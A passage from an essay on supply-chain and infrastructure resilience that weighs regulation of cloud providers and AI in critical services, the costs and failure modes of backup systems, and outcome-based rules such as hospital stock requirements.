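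Both regimes also cover only finance. A hospital, port or supermarket that depends on the same cloud company may benefit if the company becomes more reliable, but financial regulators have no duty to consider what those customers need. The EU's AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in electricity, water and road traffic. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it allows fully automated operation but requires a design that lets people oversee the system. The Act's rules for these high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, and Shelby argues that laws of this kind do not ensure continuity of service. A service that relies on an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system can still stop when the system's only supplier fails.

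### The case against redundancy

Perrow's objection to backups applies to most of these safeguards, because each adds parts, rules or connections that can fail too. Suppose one controller is down 1% of the time. Two controllers that fail independently would both be down only 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common software library, both are down about 0.11% of the time. If the mechanism that switches between them also stops everything 0.5% of the time, total downtime rises to about 0.6%. The second controller has nearly doubled the cost and cut downtime by only two fifths. If the switch failed 1% of the time, the firm would have been better off with one controller, because total downtime would be higher with two.

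Because backups add complexity, engineers can argue for simple ones. A paper list of patients or a tank of fuel adds far less complexity than a second automated system that has to stay synchronised with the first. But simple backups usually do less, so people have to accept worse service in an emergency. Regular tests also help, because they reveal a faulty switch before anyone needs it.

Consumers pay for slack through higher prices, and poorer households suffer most when food and energy become more expensive. The added cost varies widely by product. Suppose a supermarket chain sells €10 billion of goods a year and buys them for €7.3 billion, or €20 million a day. If storage, spoilage and interest cost 20% of the stock's value each year, holding an extra day of stock costs €4 million a year, or 0.04% of sales. That is a small cost for keeping more tinned food. A spare power station that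 runs for ten hours a year, or a second chip factory that stands half empty, costs far more for each emergency it helps with.

Supervision also costs money. In November 2026, the Bank of England and two other regulators asked how they should recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties, such as cloud companies, with replies due by January 19, 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If cloud companies pay, they may pass the cost on to banks, and banks to their customers. High compliance costs could also discourage new suppliers, which an economy that depends on a few large suppliers needs.

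Defenders of efficiency also object that a fixed requirement may protect old methods. If AI lets a hospital find a missing drug in minutes, forcing it to hold the same stock as in 2010 could waste money that would save more lives elsewhere. A rule could instead specify the result, such as treating urgent patients for a week without deliveries, and let the hospital choose between stock, alternative suppliers and better forecasts. British financial rules already work partly this way. Firms set a limit on how much disruption each important service can tolerate and have to show they could stay within it.

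It is harder to check that a hospital can maintain its supplies in an emergency than to check its stock. An inspector can count boxes of insulin in an afternoon, but a hospital's promise to find replacements depends on suppliers that may all be busy when an emergency comes. The most convincing test would be to stop the hospital's deliveries for a few days without warning, but few regulators would dare to do this.
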